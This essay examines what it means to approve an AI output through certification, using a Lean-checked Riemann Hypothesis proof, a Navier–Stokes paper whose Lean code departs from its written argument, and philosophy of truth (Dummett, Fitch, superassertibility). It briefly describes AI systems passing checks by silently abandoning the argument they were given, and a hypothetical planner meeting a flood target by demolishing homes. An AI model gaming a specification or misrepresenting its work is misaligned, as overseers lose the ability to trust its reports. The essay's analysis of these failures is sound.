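Levent Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November 2026 with a four-page note and no paper. The code has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge isn't yet expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that he warned that his own account of them "might make zero sense". So nobody, including Alpöge, could vouch for the proof from having read and understood it.

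Eight days earlier, Buzzard had posted four questions to ask about any AI-generated collection of Lean code. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists them:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

Only the question about the informal statement needs human judgement, because no program knows what mathematicians mean by "the Riemann Hypothesis". As the Lean community warns, anyone can write a complicated statement, name it `TheRiemannHypothesis`, and prove something else entirely. In this case the formal statement was older than the proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe a project that added it to Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and the library's maintainers have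 checked it. In ordinary notation, it says that for every complex number $s$,

$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s\neq 1,\quad s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\ldots\}\;\;\Longrightarrow\;\;\operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12.$$

Most of this matches the textbook statement. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it an arbitrary one there. The condition $s \neq 1$ keeps that value from affecting the hypothesis. Mathematicians have to notice details like this when they compare a formal statement with the one they have in mind, but here they only had to check one line and the definitions behind it. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also tested whether the result could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

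Compiling took computing time but little thought. Sutherland compiled all the files without errors, and so did dozens of other people.

Code can compile and still prove the wrong theorem, for instance if its author has quietly changed what a symbol means. Two tools, comparator and con-leche, guard against this by checking the proved theorem against Mathlib's own statement, and both confirmed the match. Sutherland found that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so it doesn't assume the hypothesis along the way.

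The remaining risk is a bug in the kernel. Lean has had bugs, but Hindustan Times points out that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. Sutherland ran the proof through nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, which accepted it in under 28 minutes, and through con-leche, which took 3 minutes and 15 seconds. A third checker, lean4lean, reached its limit on computing steps in five of the files and accepted them once he raised the limit.

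Lean is also a full programming language, and *Verifying leangoppa* (2023) warns that malicious code anywhere in a project can compromise the verification. The checkers therefore worked on an export of the proof that contains proof terms but no executable code. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that con-leche and another checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can never accept an incorrect proof. Checking those proofs also requires trusting some software, but an error would have to get past several programs written by different people.

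On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement certifying that the formal statement and the proof are correct. According to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), Sutherland's log of 22 November still listed a replay of the full export by Lean's official kernel and an end-to-end check as unfinished, while the completed checks had found no errors. The certified result also covers the generalised hypothesis, but only for Dirichlet L-functions.

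The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, instead requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Kenh14's *Tuyên bố dùng AI giải xong bài toán 167 năm tuổi*, relaying The Register, says that the institute has since changed the label to "active", which still does not mean solved.

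### How long is the proof?

Many reports said that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, a figure that came from Alpöge, who later called it a joke. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* reports that the company Axiom Math recently translated about 7,654 pages of algebraic geometry into about 16 million lines of Lean. At that ratio, the Riemann code would correspond to about 8,300 pages, though the ratio could be quite different for code that Alpöge described as full of garbage. HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している* reports that Abhishek Saha, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London, expects that a readable version could be under 10,000 pages and perhaps under 1,000.

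People have already shortened the code. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports one version of 300,000 lines and another of 76,000, which people compressed as much as they could. At a line a minute for eight hours a day, a person would need nearly a century to read the original and a little over five months to read the shortest version, though heavily compressed code is harder to follow. The text that Alpöge released was too long for anyone to read, but that may not be true of every proof of the theorem.

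### A certificate covers only the text it checks

Unlike the Riemann proof, OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, had a written version to compare with the code. In September 2026 the company released a paper claiming that solutions of these equations can blow up, meaning that some quantity, such as speed, grows without limit in a finite time. The paper came with Lean code, which many readers took as proof that the paper was right.

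Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that this doesn't follow. They start with a school-level example. The polynomial $p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative for $x \geq -1$. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a false proof of this, which factors the polynomial as

$$p(x) = (x-1)(x+1)^2,$$

and asked it to turn the argument into Lean. The factorisation is wrong: at $x = 0$ the right-hand side is $-1$, while $p(0) = 1$. The correct one is $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. The model returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorisation. Anyone who saw only that the code compiled might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

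They found similar differences in the Navier–Stokes material. In one of the paper's lemmas, controlling $m+4$ derivatives of a function is enough to control the first $m$ derivatives of another function derived from it. The closest result in the Lean code needs $m+5$. The code also proves a different bound on a pressure term, using a different argument. It therefore does not support the paper's version of either step.

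The way AI systems produce these translations makes such differences likely. The system has a correct formal statement of the theorem and a written proof to guide it. It drafts Lean code, runs the checker, and revises the code until the checker accepts it. No step compares the code with the written proof. If the written proof has a gap, the system can only succeed by departing from it.

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Needing one more derivative may do no harm when the functions have derivatives of every order. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen himself thinks the Lean code solves the Navier–Stokes problem, and that OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two distinct proofs. The theorem therefore has good support, but the paper needs referees like any other.

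Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical texts faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem. As with halting, a result about all texts doesn't prevent anyone from comparing two particular ones, as they did. But their comparison was slow and careful, required people who could read both the analysis and the code, and covered only a few passages.

Scrutiny of a written proof can also be fast. On the day Alpöge released his code, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same generalised hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. According to Torres, Vakil added about eight hours later that several people had reported problems they found with the help of AI models. People could read Masullo's argument, but it had no certificate, so its acceptance depended on whether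 readers found errors.

### What people approve when they approve a certified proof

When mathematicians accept the Riemann proof, they are approving a short statement $S$ and a checking procedure $V$. They have looked at both closely. They have not looked closely at the output $o$, and they accept it by a rule:

$$\text{if } V(S, o) = \text{"accept", then } o \text{ is a correct proof of } S.$$

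This rule fills the gap that an unread proof seemed to leave only if C, the conditions in which the evaluator E judges, includes tools that can check the proof. If E is a mathematician with only a pencil, she still can't tell whether the proof is valid. If C gives her a computer, Lean and some independent kernels, she can find out in an afternoon, and the proof becomes a checkable output. She doesn't have to extrapolate from shorter proofs she has read, because the kernels examine every step of this one.

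But she has established something narrower than a referee would. Her verdict depends only on whether the checker accepts the proof, so it would be the same if someone replaced the 17 million lines with the 76,000-line version, or added another million lines of valid but pointless lemmas. The certificate shows only that the proof is correct, and she can't judge whether it is good mathematics until someone digests the argument. Some mathematicians have already started on readable versions, and others complain that the code has taught them nothing.

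It also changes where false approval can come from. A referee who reads a long proof can miss a bad step anywhere in it, while someone who relies on a certificate is far more likely to go wrong at the top of the file, by approving a statement that doesn't mean what she thinks it means. Millions of lines of correct reasoning could then support a different claim. CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu* reports that people recently found mismatched statements or non-standard assumptions in some of the Lean proofs that OpenAI has published. According to Torres, Buzzard noted on 12 November that nobody had yet run the stricter tests on many of the company's October results.

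A rejection from the checker is also less informative than an acceptance. It shows that the submitted text isn't a complete proof, but the theorem may still be true and the mistake may take only a minute to fix.

Some mathematicians now approve a result only after a machine has certified it. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) mentions that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had worked with Alpöge on fluid equations, held back a result because Lean hadn't verified it yet. Others still rely on expert judgment. OpenAI says that its model has proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, rests on firm mathematical foundations. The company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decide what to do with it, and they want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it. Outsiders could eventually rerun the Lean check on Buckmaster's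 result, but to accept a committee's verdict they have to trust its members.

### Designs and plans

Certification also works in other fields wherever people can write down what success means. Engineers already use formal verification on chip designs. Klaus and colleagues used tools to translate cryptographic code from Rust into Lean, then had AI systems prove that the code meets its specification. Cryptography suits this method well because the mathematics the code must implement is exact and existed before the code.

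Even there, someone has to check whether the proof applies to the product people use. Amazon Web Services has a language called Cedar for writing rules about who may access what. According to Lean's website, the company's engineers write a model of Cedar in Lean and prove security properties of the model. Because the proof covers only the model, they then run the model and the production code on the same inputs to see whether they behave alike. This is the Navier–Stokes problem again, with a running program in place of a paper, except that the engineers routinely compare the program with the model.

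Public policy sometimes has an exact specification too. Mehta mentions that researchers in France have used formal verification to find bugs in software that calculates family benefits. The law sets how much each family should receive, so the software's calculations can be right or wrong. The verification doesn't check whether those amounts are fair.

Some parts of the thirty-year plan for a coastal city are like the benefits calculation. A computer could certify that the plan stays within budget, that the bond payments add up, and that a wall of a given height would hold back every storm in a given set of simulations. A plan could pass all these checks and still be bad. Suppose the council tries to state the rest of what it wants formally, and asks for a plan under which no home floods in any of fifty storm scenarios. A system could satisfy this by demolishing every home near the water.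 If the council rules out demolition, the system might protect the homes and let the hospital flood. Each correction improves the statement, but the council discovers what it left out only by judging plans itself, which certification was meant to make unnecessary. The statement also covers only the fifty scenarios, and a real storm may not resemble any of them.

Mathematicians have agreed for well over a century on what the Riemann Hypothesis means, and they want a proof of exactly that statement. The members of a city council, however, may disagree about what a plan is for, and a formal statement that they all sign may only hide the disagreement. If they approve the statement and the proof checker but never examine the plan, they can be certain that the plan satisfies the statement even when the statement doesn't describe what any of them wants.

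## Whether an output can be true when no one could ever establish it

Although a proof checker can settle whether 17 million lines of code prove a theorem, no tool can show whether a sailor sang before he drowned alone in 1740. If he did, an AI system that outputs "he sang" is right, even though no evaluator could ever have good grounds for approving the output. Philosophers disagree about whether a claim can be true in such a case, and their positions correspond to the options for someone who defines alignment by approval.

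### How well a fact can be hidden

Some facts can't be known when an output has to be judged but can be established later. Nobody can say today how many severe storms will hit a coastal city in the 2040s, but people in 2050 will be able to look it up.

There are other facts that no one ever learns, although someone could have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (2001) gives the example of whether Julius Caesar's heart skipped a beat as he crossed the Rubicon. A doctor taking his pulse could have noticed. Similarly, a fisherman in a nearby boat could have heard the sailor.

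There may also be facts that no possible evaluator could reach. A statement is verification-transcendent if it could be true although no one could ever establish it. As Crispin Wright explained in *Truth Conditions and Criteria* (1976), realists about truth allow for such statements because they think a condition beyond all actual or possible verification can make a sentence true. How many such statements there are depends on which evaluators count as possible, and *Anti-realist Semantics* concedes that people may disagree about where our possible awareness ends. If a time traveller counts, for example, the sailor's song is a fact that someone could establish, even though everyone missed it.

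In his 1959 essay "Truth", Michael Dummett described a harder case, asking whether Jones, who died without ever facing danger, was brave. To call him brave is to claim that he would have acted bravely in danger. Ask Philosopher's *Michael Dummett’s ‘Truth’* (2017) mentions two things that might make the claim true, the structure of Jones's brain and what happens in other possible worlds. Dummett only raised the question, and ended with a picture of reality as something that comes into existence as people probe it. A witness could have heard the sailor, but it isn't clear that there was anything to find in Jones's case. A claim about what an evaluator would approve in conditions that never arise has the same form as the claim about Jones.

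### Dummett's two arguments

In later work Dummett attacked the idea of verification-transcendent truth through the theory of meaning. His target was semantic realism, the view that we understand a sentence by knowing what would make it true, even if we have no guarantee of ever recognising that it is true. Miller (2026), in *Realism*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out Dummett's manifestation argument in steps, which come to this:

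1. We understand sentences such as "every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes", for which we know no method that is sure to produce a proof or a counterexample.
2. To understand a sentence is to know its truth-condition, meaning what has to be the case for it to be true.
3. Suppose, with the realist, that this condition may hold even if nobody can recognise that it does.
4. Then we know truth-conditions of that kind.
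5. Understanding a sentence is a practical ability.
6. If so, our knowledge of its truth-condition must show in how we exercise the ability.
7. Nothing we do with the sentence shows knowledge of a condition that could hold unrecognised.
8. So the supposition in step 3 is false.

Wright defends step 7 by listing what competent speakers do. They weigh evidence for the sentence, notice when they have none, and work out what follows from it. Their behavior would look the same if they knew only what would justify asserting the sentence. With a sentence like "this is bitter", by contrast, a speaker can show that she knows the truth-condition by tasting the food.

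Perhaps the most persuasive reply, according to the encyclopedia's entry on metaphysical realism, is that people understand a sentence through its parts. They know what "sailor", "sang" and "before" mean and how to combine them, so they understand the sentence about 1740 without having to witness anything. Anti-realists answer that this shows only how readily people stretch the notion of truth to cases where it doesn't apply.

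Some realists reject step 5 and treat understanding as a state of mind, which needn't show fully in behaviour. They can point to experiments by the psychologist Wim De Neys and others, in which most students deny that "boats have wheels" follows from "all vehicles have wheels" and "boats are vehicles". But the students take longer over such arguments, and their skin conductance rises, which suggests that they notice the conflict with logic. So people may grasp a rule that their answers don't reveal. Dummett's supporters can reply that meaning has to be open to other speakers, who don't measure each other's skin conductance. Miller (2002), in *What is the Manifestation Argument?*, separates a strong version of the challenge from a weak one, and argues that anti-realists in effect concede that realists can meet the strong one.

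Dummett's acquisition argument is about learning:

1. Children learn what a sentence means from the way competent speakers use it.
2. Speakers use sentences in response to circumstances they can detect.
3. So children can't learn to connect a sentence with circumstances that nobody can detect.
4. If realists were right, understanding some sentences would require that connection.
5. Children do come to understand those sentences, so realists are wrong.

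Realists again reply that children learn words and ways of combining them, and can then understand sentences about circumstances nobody has detected. They add that a child can get the idea of undetectable truth just by learning the word "or". For example, the number of dinosaurs that ever lived was odd or even, so one of those two claims must be true, though nobody will ever find out which. An anti-realist can answer that someone could have counted the dinosaurs, so the example shows a truth that everyone missed, not one that no possible evaluator could have established. The same answer works for the sailor example but not for the Jones example.

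Developmental psychology gives realists some further support. Experiments that track where babies look suggest that four-month-olds represent an object partly hidden by a screen as continuing behind it. Children may therefore have thoughts about things they can't detect before they learn any words for them.

Accepting Dummett's arguments usually means giving up classical logic, which treats "he sang or he didn't" as true whatever the evidence. Anti-realists usually adopt intuitionistic logic instead, which lets people assert an "or" statement only when they have grounds for it. Wright (1981), in *Dummett and Revisionism*, asked what options remain for someone who finds the arguments compelling but doesn't want to revise so much of ordinary reasoning.

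### Warrant that no further information would overturn

An anti-realist can't simply equate truth with what people now have reason to believe, because they sometimes have reason to believe falsehoods. Wright therefore proposed superassertibility. As Edwards (1996), in *Anti-realist truth and concepts of superassertibility*, summarises it, a statement is superassertible if some available state of information warrants it and every achievable enlargement of that state warrants it too:

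$$p \text{ is superassertible} \iff \exists i\,\bigl(i \text{ warrants } p \;\wedge\; \forall j \supseteq i,\; j \text{ warrants } p\bigr)$$

Here $i$ and $j$ are states of information that people could reach. If a proof has a mistake in line nine million, the claim that it is valid isn't superassertible, even if every referee has approved the proof, because someone could find the mistake. Superassertibility is therefore a much better standard than a single verdict. But no available information warrants either "he sang" or "he didn't sing", so neither is superassertible.

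Edwards objects that many tests can give the wrong result even in ideal conditions. Suppose a letter turns up in which another ship's captain reports the singing. The letter is a forgery, the sailor drowned in silence, and every trace of the forgery is gone. No information anyone could obtain would overturn the claim that he sang, so the claim is superassertible and, on this theory, true. A defender could object that the example simply assumes a hidden fact, that he drowned in silence, but most people would reject the theory rather than give up that fact.

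### Correct because approved

Anyone who defines a correct output as an approved one is an anti-realist about correctness. They deny the realist's claim that an output can be correct even if no evaluator could tell, just as Dummett's anti-realist denies that a sentence can be true even if no one could recognise its truth.

She can still be a realist about everything else. Miller notes that philosophers more often accept realism about some topics and not others than accept or reject it across the board. *A Dogma of Metaphysical Realism* (Anderson 1995) challenges the assumption that anyone who believes in a mind-independent world should also be a semantic realist about every statement about that world.

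The definition implies more than that a good evaluator gets things right. Suppose E's verdicts in conditions C always match the facts. Wright's work on judgement distinguishes two ways this could happen. E may be tracking facts that hold independently of her, or her verdicts may determine what the facts are. Correctness consists in approval only in the second case, which Wright thinks is plausible for colours, since what people would judge in good light may settle whether a thing is red.

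He sets conditions for such cases, and two of them are hard to meet here. C must not amount to "whatever it takes to get the answer right", and whether C holds must not depend on the facts that the verdicts are supposed to determine. If C gives E all the relevant information about the sailor, that information includes whether he sang, so her approval would only reflect a fact that already held.

For outputs that are claims, the definition also conflicts with a platitude. It seems obvious that the output "he sang" is correct if and only if he sang. Combined with the definition, this gives:

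$$\text{he sang} \iff E \text{ approves, or would approve, of the output "he sang"}$$

A realist about the past can't accept this, because what happened in 1740 doesn't depend on an evaluator born centuries later. If she keeps the definition, she has to give up the platitude and allow that the output may be true without being correct in the defined sense.

A thoroughgoing anti-realist can keep both, because she holds that there is no truth about the song beyond what someone could in principle establish. She can say only that nobody has grounds to assert "he sang or he didn't", not that he neither sang nor failed to sing, because that is a contradiction in both intuitionistic and classical logic.

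### The Church–Fitch result

Many anti-realists hold that every truth could be known, though nobody knows them all. In *Tennant's troubles*, Timothy Williamson recalls that anti-realists at Oxford in the 1970s took this position without mentioning an argument against it that the logician Frederic Fitch had published in 1963. Fitch argued that if every truth can be known, then every truth is already known. He had learned the argument in 1945 from an anonymous referee, who was identified sixty years later as Alonzo Church.

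Let $Kp$ mean that someone at some time knows that $p$, and let $\Diamond$ mean "it is possible that". The anti-realist's principle is that $p \rightarrow \Diamond Kp$ for every $p$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch’s Paradox of Knowability* (2002) gives the derivation:

1. $p \wedge \neg Kp$. Assume that some truth is one nobody ever knows.
2. $(p \wedge \neg Kp) \rightarrow \Diamond K(p \wedge \neg Kp)$. Apply the principle to line 1 as a whole.
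3. $\Diamond K(p \wedge \neg Kp)$. This follows from lines 1 and 2.
4. $K(p \wedge \neg Kp)$. Suppose, in order to refute it, that someone knows this.
5. $Kp \wedge K\neg Kp$. Anyone who knows a conjunction knows both parts (distribution).
6. $Kp \wedge \neg Kp$. What anyone knows is true (factivity), so the right-hand part gives $\neg Kp$.
7. $\neg K(p \wedge \neg Kp)$. Line 6 is a contradiction, so the supposition in line 4 is false.
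8. $\Box \neg K(p \wedge \neg Kp)$. Line 7 rests on no assumptions, so it holds necessarily.
9. $\neg \Diamond K(p \wedge \neg Kp)$. What is necessarily false is impossible, and this contradicts line 3.
10. $\neg(p \wedge \neg Kp)$. So the assumption in line 1 is false for every $p$.
11. $p \rightarrow Kp$. For every truth, someone at some time knows it.

If the sentence "he sang, and nobody ever knows that he sang" is true, nobody could ever know it. Anyone who knew it would have to know that he sang, and that would make the rest of the sentence false.

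Fitch used the result to protect a definition of value that looks much like an approval-based one. He proposed, roughly, that a thing is valuable to a person if there is some truth such that, if she knew it, she would desire the thing. If nobody could know that truth, the condition "if she knew it" could never be met and the definition would become trivial, so he restricted the definition to knowable truths.

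### Certified or approved in place of known

We can replace $K$ throughout the argument with $\mathrm{Cert}$, where $\mathrm{Cert}(p)$ means that E certifies at some time that $p$. The starting principle becomes that E could certify every true output, which will appeal to anyone who wants approval to coincide with truth. The conclusion becomes that E does certify every true output. That inference depends on the premises about knowledge also holding for certification.

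Distribution holds for a proof assistant, since a user who has a proof of "A and B" can extract a proof of A, provided that "certified" covers results obtained this way. It's less secure for approval, since a councillor may approve a package that pairs a sea wall with a new tax without approving of the tax. But rejecting distribution offers little protection against the argument, because Williamson and others have found versions that don't need it.

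Factivity holds if certification guarantees truth, as when a proof checker's kernel has no bugs and the formal statement means what its readers think it means. The guarantee has to be part of what "certified" means, because line 8 moves from what logic proves to what is necessary. An evaluator who merely happens never to make a mistake isn't enough.

Ordinary approval isn't factive, because evaluators sometimes approve falsehoods. If we replace "knows" with "approves", line 6 no longer follows from line 5. E might approve the claim "he sang, and I never approve the claim that he sang" and be wrong about her own verdicts.

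Weaker premises still restore the conclusion. San points out in *Fitch's Paradox and Level-Bridging Principles* that line 6 uses factivity only for a claim of the form "nobody knows that $p$". For approval, it would be enough that E is never wrong when she approves the claim that she doesn't approve something. But people can be wrong about their own attitudes. San borrows the example of a man who sincerely denies thinking women less intelligent, but whose behaviour shows that he does think so. Likewise, a rater may deny that she ever approves flattery when her record shows that she often does.

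San proves that even this much accuracy isn't necessary. If an evaluator is consistent, any principle that links what she approves to the claims she approves about her own approvals is enough. For example, the principle could be that if she approves the claim that she approves $p$, then she approves $p$. So an evaluator doesn't avoid the result just by being fallible. The result wouldn't apply to an evaluator who could approve anything, perhaps under hypnosis, but then we would learn nothing about an output from knowing that E could approve it.

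### Tennant's and Edgington's repairs

Neil Tennant limits the principle to "Cartesian" statements, those that someone could know without contradiction. "He sang" is Cartesian, but "he sang, and nobody ever knows it" isn't, so the restriction rules out line 2. An approval-based definition could use the same restriction and lose only some very odd outputs. Critics object that the restriction's only purpose is to avoid the paradox. Tennant replies that the serious dispute was always about whether a subject matter, such as the distant past, could contain truths that no one can know, and that a logical trick doesn't settle it.

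Williamson tried to revive the paradox with statements that seem Cartesian. Suppose there is a piece of Roman pottery at a certain spot and nobody ever knows it, and let $n$ be the number of books on his desk. Then "there is pottery there, and if anyone knows it, $n$ is even" is true, because a conditional with a false "if" part counts as true. The same statement with "odd" is true for the same reason. If each statement could be known, $n$ could be even and could be odd, which is impossible because $n$ is a fixed number. Tennant answers that if $n$ is 13, knowing the "even" version would imply that 13 is even, so that version isn't Cartesian.

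Dorothy Edgington distinguishes the situation in which someone knows a thing from the situation her knowledge is about. On her version of the principle that every truth can be known, if $p$ is actually true, then someone in a possible situation could know that $p$ is true in the actual one. For example, a fisherman who was never there might have been, and in that possible situation the sailor has company. To satisfy the principle, the fisherman would have to know that in the actual situation the sailor sang alone and nobody ever found out.

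Williamson objects that the fisherman cannot single out our situation, since nothing here affects him and when he says "actual" he refers to his own situation. Edgington has since defended cases in which the possible knower shares the relevant history with the actual world.

Her distinction matters to anyone who defines acceptability by possible approval. *Factive knowability and the problem of possible omniscience* reports that several philosophers object to the original principle because the fact that someone could know $p$ doesn't imply that $p$ is true. In one possible situation a fisherman hears the sailor sing, and in another he watches the sailor drown in silence. If an output were acceptable whenever E could certify it in some possible situation, "he sang" and "he didn't sing" would both be acceptable. The definition has to require a verdict about the actual world, and Edgington has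 trouble securing that kind of verdict.

Intuitionists accept the derivation through line 10 but reject the step to line 11. Their logic then commits them to saying that if nobody ever knows that $p$, then $p$ is false, which is hard to believe when $p$ is a claim about a song in 1740. Philosophers still disagree about whether the proof goes wrong and, if so, where.

### Acceptable if true, whoever can tell

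The rival to all approval-based definitions leaves the evaluator out:

*Output o is acceptable if and only if o is true, or does what was asked, whoever can tell.*

Its advantage is that approving something false is plainly an error, even if nobody ever finds the mistake. A defender of approval can say that a referee who missed a bad step would have rejected the proof had she noticed it, but this reply gives the right answer only because C now refers to the mistake.

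The ground-truth definition also has drawbacks. "True" is clear enough for a claim about a sailor, but "does what was asked" requires someone to specify success, which the city council couldn't do for its thirty-year plan. Without a specification, there is no fact about whether a plan does what was asked.

Value questions may have no answer that is independent of all evaluators. Wright contrasts moral facts with the fact that a pond has frozen over. The ice can explain why someone believes the pond is frozen, but also why the goldfish gather at the bottom, why a walker slips, and why a thermometer reads zero. The unfairness of a plan seems to explain only what people think and do because they have noticed it. If so, unfairness is less independent of us than ice is. Yet Wright also argues that moral truth doesn't consist in anyone's best judgement, so an approval-based definition can't simply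 replace ground truth where it is missing. Even many moral realists deny that moral truths could be forever undetectable.

Nor can anyone apply the ground-truth definition directly to the hard cases. Wright (1996) argues that a reason to think a sentence true is also a warrant for accepting it, and vice versa. Telling a rater to approve only true outputs therefore gives her no more guidance than telling her to approve what she has good grounds to accept. Under either definition, she would search the same empty records to check the claim about the sailor, and she would approve the output if she were shown the forged letter. That output would then be acceptable under the approval-based definition but unacceptable under the ground-truth definition, although nobody would ever have a reason to think it unacceptable.

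## Whether a better-informed evaluator would settle the verdict

A rater cannot judge whether the sailor sang if the only records she can search are empty. Defenders of approval-based definitions usually respond by asking what she would say with more knowledge, time or help. This replaces her with an idealised evaluator, a hypothetical one who knows more, thinks for longer or has more ability than any actual person.

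Christiano thinks people need only a small improvement to judge what an AI system does. They would have to become far wiser to rate a whole possible future, but to rate an action well enough to guide the system, they need to know everything the system knows "and nothing more". In his example, an AI must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. A judge who has at least as much evidence as the AI and thinks for at least as long can say which box is likelier to contain the diamond without opening either, and the AI should pick that one.

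By this standard E can judge the thirty-year plan now, because she only has to decide whether it is the best bet given the forecasts the system had. She can also judge the answer about the sailor. If the system had no evidence that he sang, she would reasonably disapprove of a flat "he sang", even if he did sing. But her verdict is about whether the system should have given that answer, not whether it is true. The proof is harder for her, because the system may know all 17 million lines. Christiano hopes that AI assistants can help people understand whatever the systems they oversee understand, but he regards this as an open question.

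### More time and more ability

Suppose C gives E as long as she likes. Christiano imagines her consulting copies of herself, who can put smaller questions to further copies, rather than living for centuries. If each copy read a line a minute for eight hours, about 35,000 copies could read the Riemann proof in a day and report back. This works because a proof divides into steps that one person can check. The copies could also compare far more versions of the coastal plan than a council has time for, but they would know no more than one judge does about the coming storms or the sailor.

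Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI alignment, proposed in 2004 to idealise what people want as well as what they conclude. He suggested that a very powerful AI should act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. Idealising what people want matters for the coastal plan, since residents disagree partly about which districts deserve saving, but it doesn't help determine whether a proof is valid or a sailor sang. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to act only on wishes that converge, so his proposal gives no verdict where people would still want different things after that reflection.

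Greater ability helps most with the proof. A mathematician who could hold 17 million lines in her head would find any mistake or see that there was none, whatever her values. But people who become more capable and better informed may also come to care about different things. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, asks how a person can compare a religious life with a secular one when either choice will change what she values. She concludes that a fully informed self may have no authority over the actual one. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* by proposing that the informed self's starting motives include the person's ideals about who to become. That would help residents who have such ideals. Others might find that their informed selves approve a plan they hate, and could fairly ask why that verdict should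 count as theirs.

### Giving the evaluator the missing facts

In the sailor's case, C could tell E whether he sang. But she would then only be repeating a fact that already held, and her approval would add nothing to it. The same is true of any C that gives her all the relevant information.

*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) reports an argument by the philosopher David Enoch that explains the mistake. People change the battery in a watch because they want it to show the right time, and the right time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, there would be no reason to fix it. Likewise, anyone who gives E more facts so that she will get the answer right has already accepted that her approval doesn't make an answer right.

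Sobel replies on behalf of those who think that what is good for a person depends on her desires. Someone testing which ice cream a person likes best would have her clear her palate between flavours. The tester wants her to respond to the ice cream rather than to her toothpaste. He isn't steering her towards an answer he already knows. This reply works for tastes, and perhaps for how residents would feel about living behind a sea wall. It doesn't work for the sailor, because nobody's response to the song determines whether he sang it.

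Wright (2000), in *Truth as Sort of Epistemic*, looks for conditions that would give E access to a fact without assuming what the fact is. He wants people to be able to specify these conditions by building on their ordinary idea of a good position to judge from. In an example he takes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, the best position for judging whether there is a chair in a study is in the study, with the lights on, good eyesight and a clear head. Nobody has to be able to reach such a position now, so the best judge of whether Lizzie Borden killed her parents with an axe might be someone who saw the killings.

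An evaluator in a boat within earshot would be well placed to judge the sailor's singing. But their presence would change the event, since the sailor might have shouted for help instead.

### The conditional fallacy

A definition can fail if it says that a thing has a property if and only if it would produce a certain response in conditions C, because bringing about C can change whether the thing has the property. Shope (1978), in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*, named this mistake and found it in the work of several philosophers, including John Rawls's definition of "good". Suikkanen, in *Contractualism and the conditional fallacy*, illustrates it with a shy chameleon that is green while it sits unobserved on a leaf but blushes red whenever people look at it. If red things are those that would look red to normal observers, the chameleon counts as red even while it is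 green.

Useful advice can fail in the same way. Suppose an AI system tells a city, "Get someone to inspect the harbour wall, because nobody has." This is good advice if nobody has inspected the wall. But if C requires E to have the wall inspected before she judges the advice, she would reject it as out of date.

An ideal examiner would also have to reject some claims even when they are true. One example is "no one will ever examine this question under ideal conditions", which is true of most questions. If an ideal examiner took it up, she would make it false, notice this, and reject it. So if a claim is correct exactly when she would approve it, this claim is incorrect even when it is true. Giving her more knowledge or time wouldn't help, because the claim is false whenever she examines it.

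Alvin Plantinga drew a stranger conclusion in 1982, which Brogaard and Salerno (2005), in *Anti-realism, Theism and the Conditional Fallacy*, set out step by step. Let $Q$ be the statement that ideal conditions for judging obtain, and let $B(p)$ mean that a well-placed judge believes $p$. Suppose that truth is what such a judge would believe in ideal conditions, and that this holds necessarily ($\Box$) for every $p$:

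$$\Box\bigl(p \leftrightarrow (Q \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} B(p))\bigr)$$

1. $Q \leftrightarrow (Q \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} B(Q))$. Put $Q$ itself in place of $p$.
2. $Q \rightarrow B(Q)$. If $Q$ is true, line 1 gives "if $Q$ held, the judge would believe $Q$". Since $Q$ does hold, she believes it.
3. $\Box(Q \rightarrow B(Q))$. Line 2 rests only on a necessary truth, so it is necessary too.
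4. $Q \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} B(Q)$. A necessary link between two statements supports the matching "would" statement.
5. $Q$. This follows from lines 1 and 4.

So ideal conditions already hold. Plantinga used one more principle of modal logic to show that they hold necessarily, and he concluded that the only sensible way to hold this view of truth is to believe in God. The same argument applies to someone who defines correct claims by ideal approval and also accepts that "he sang" is correct if and only if he sang. Her premises would imply that an ideal evaluator is already at work.

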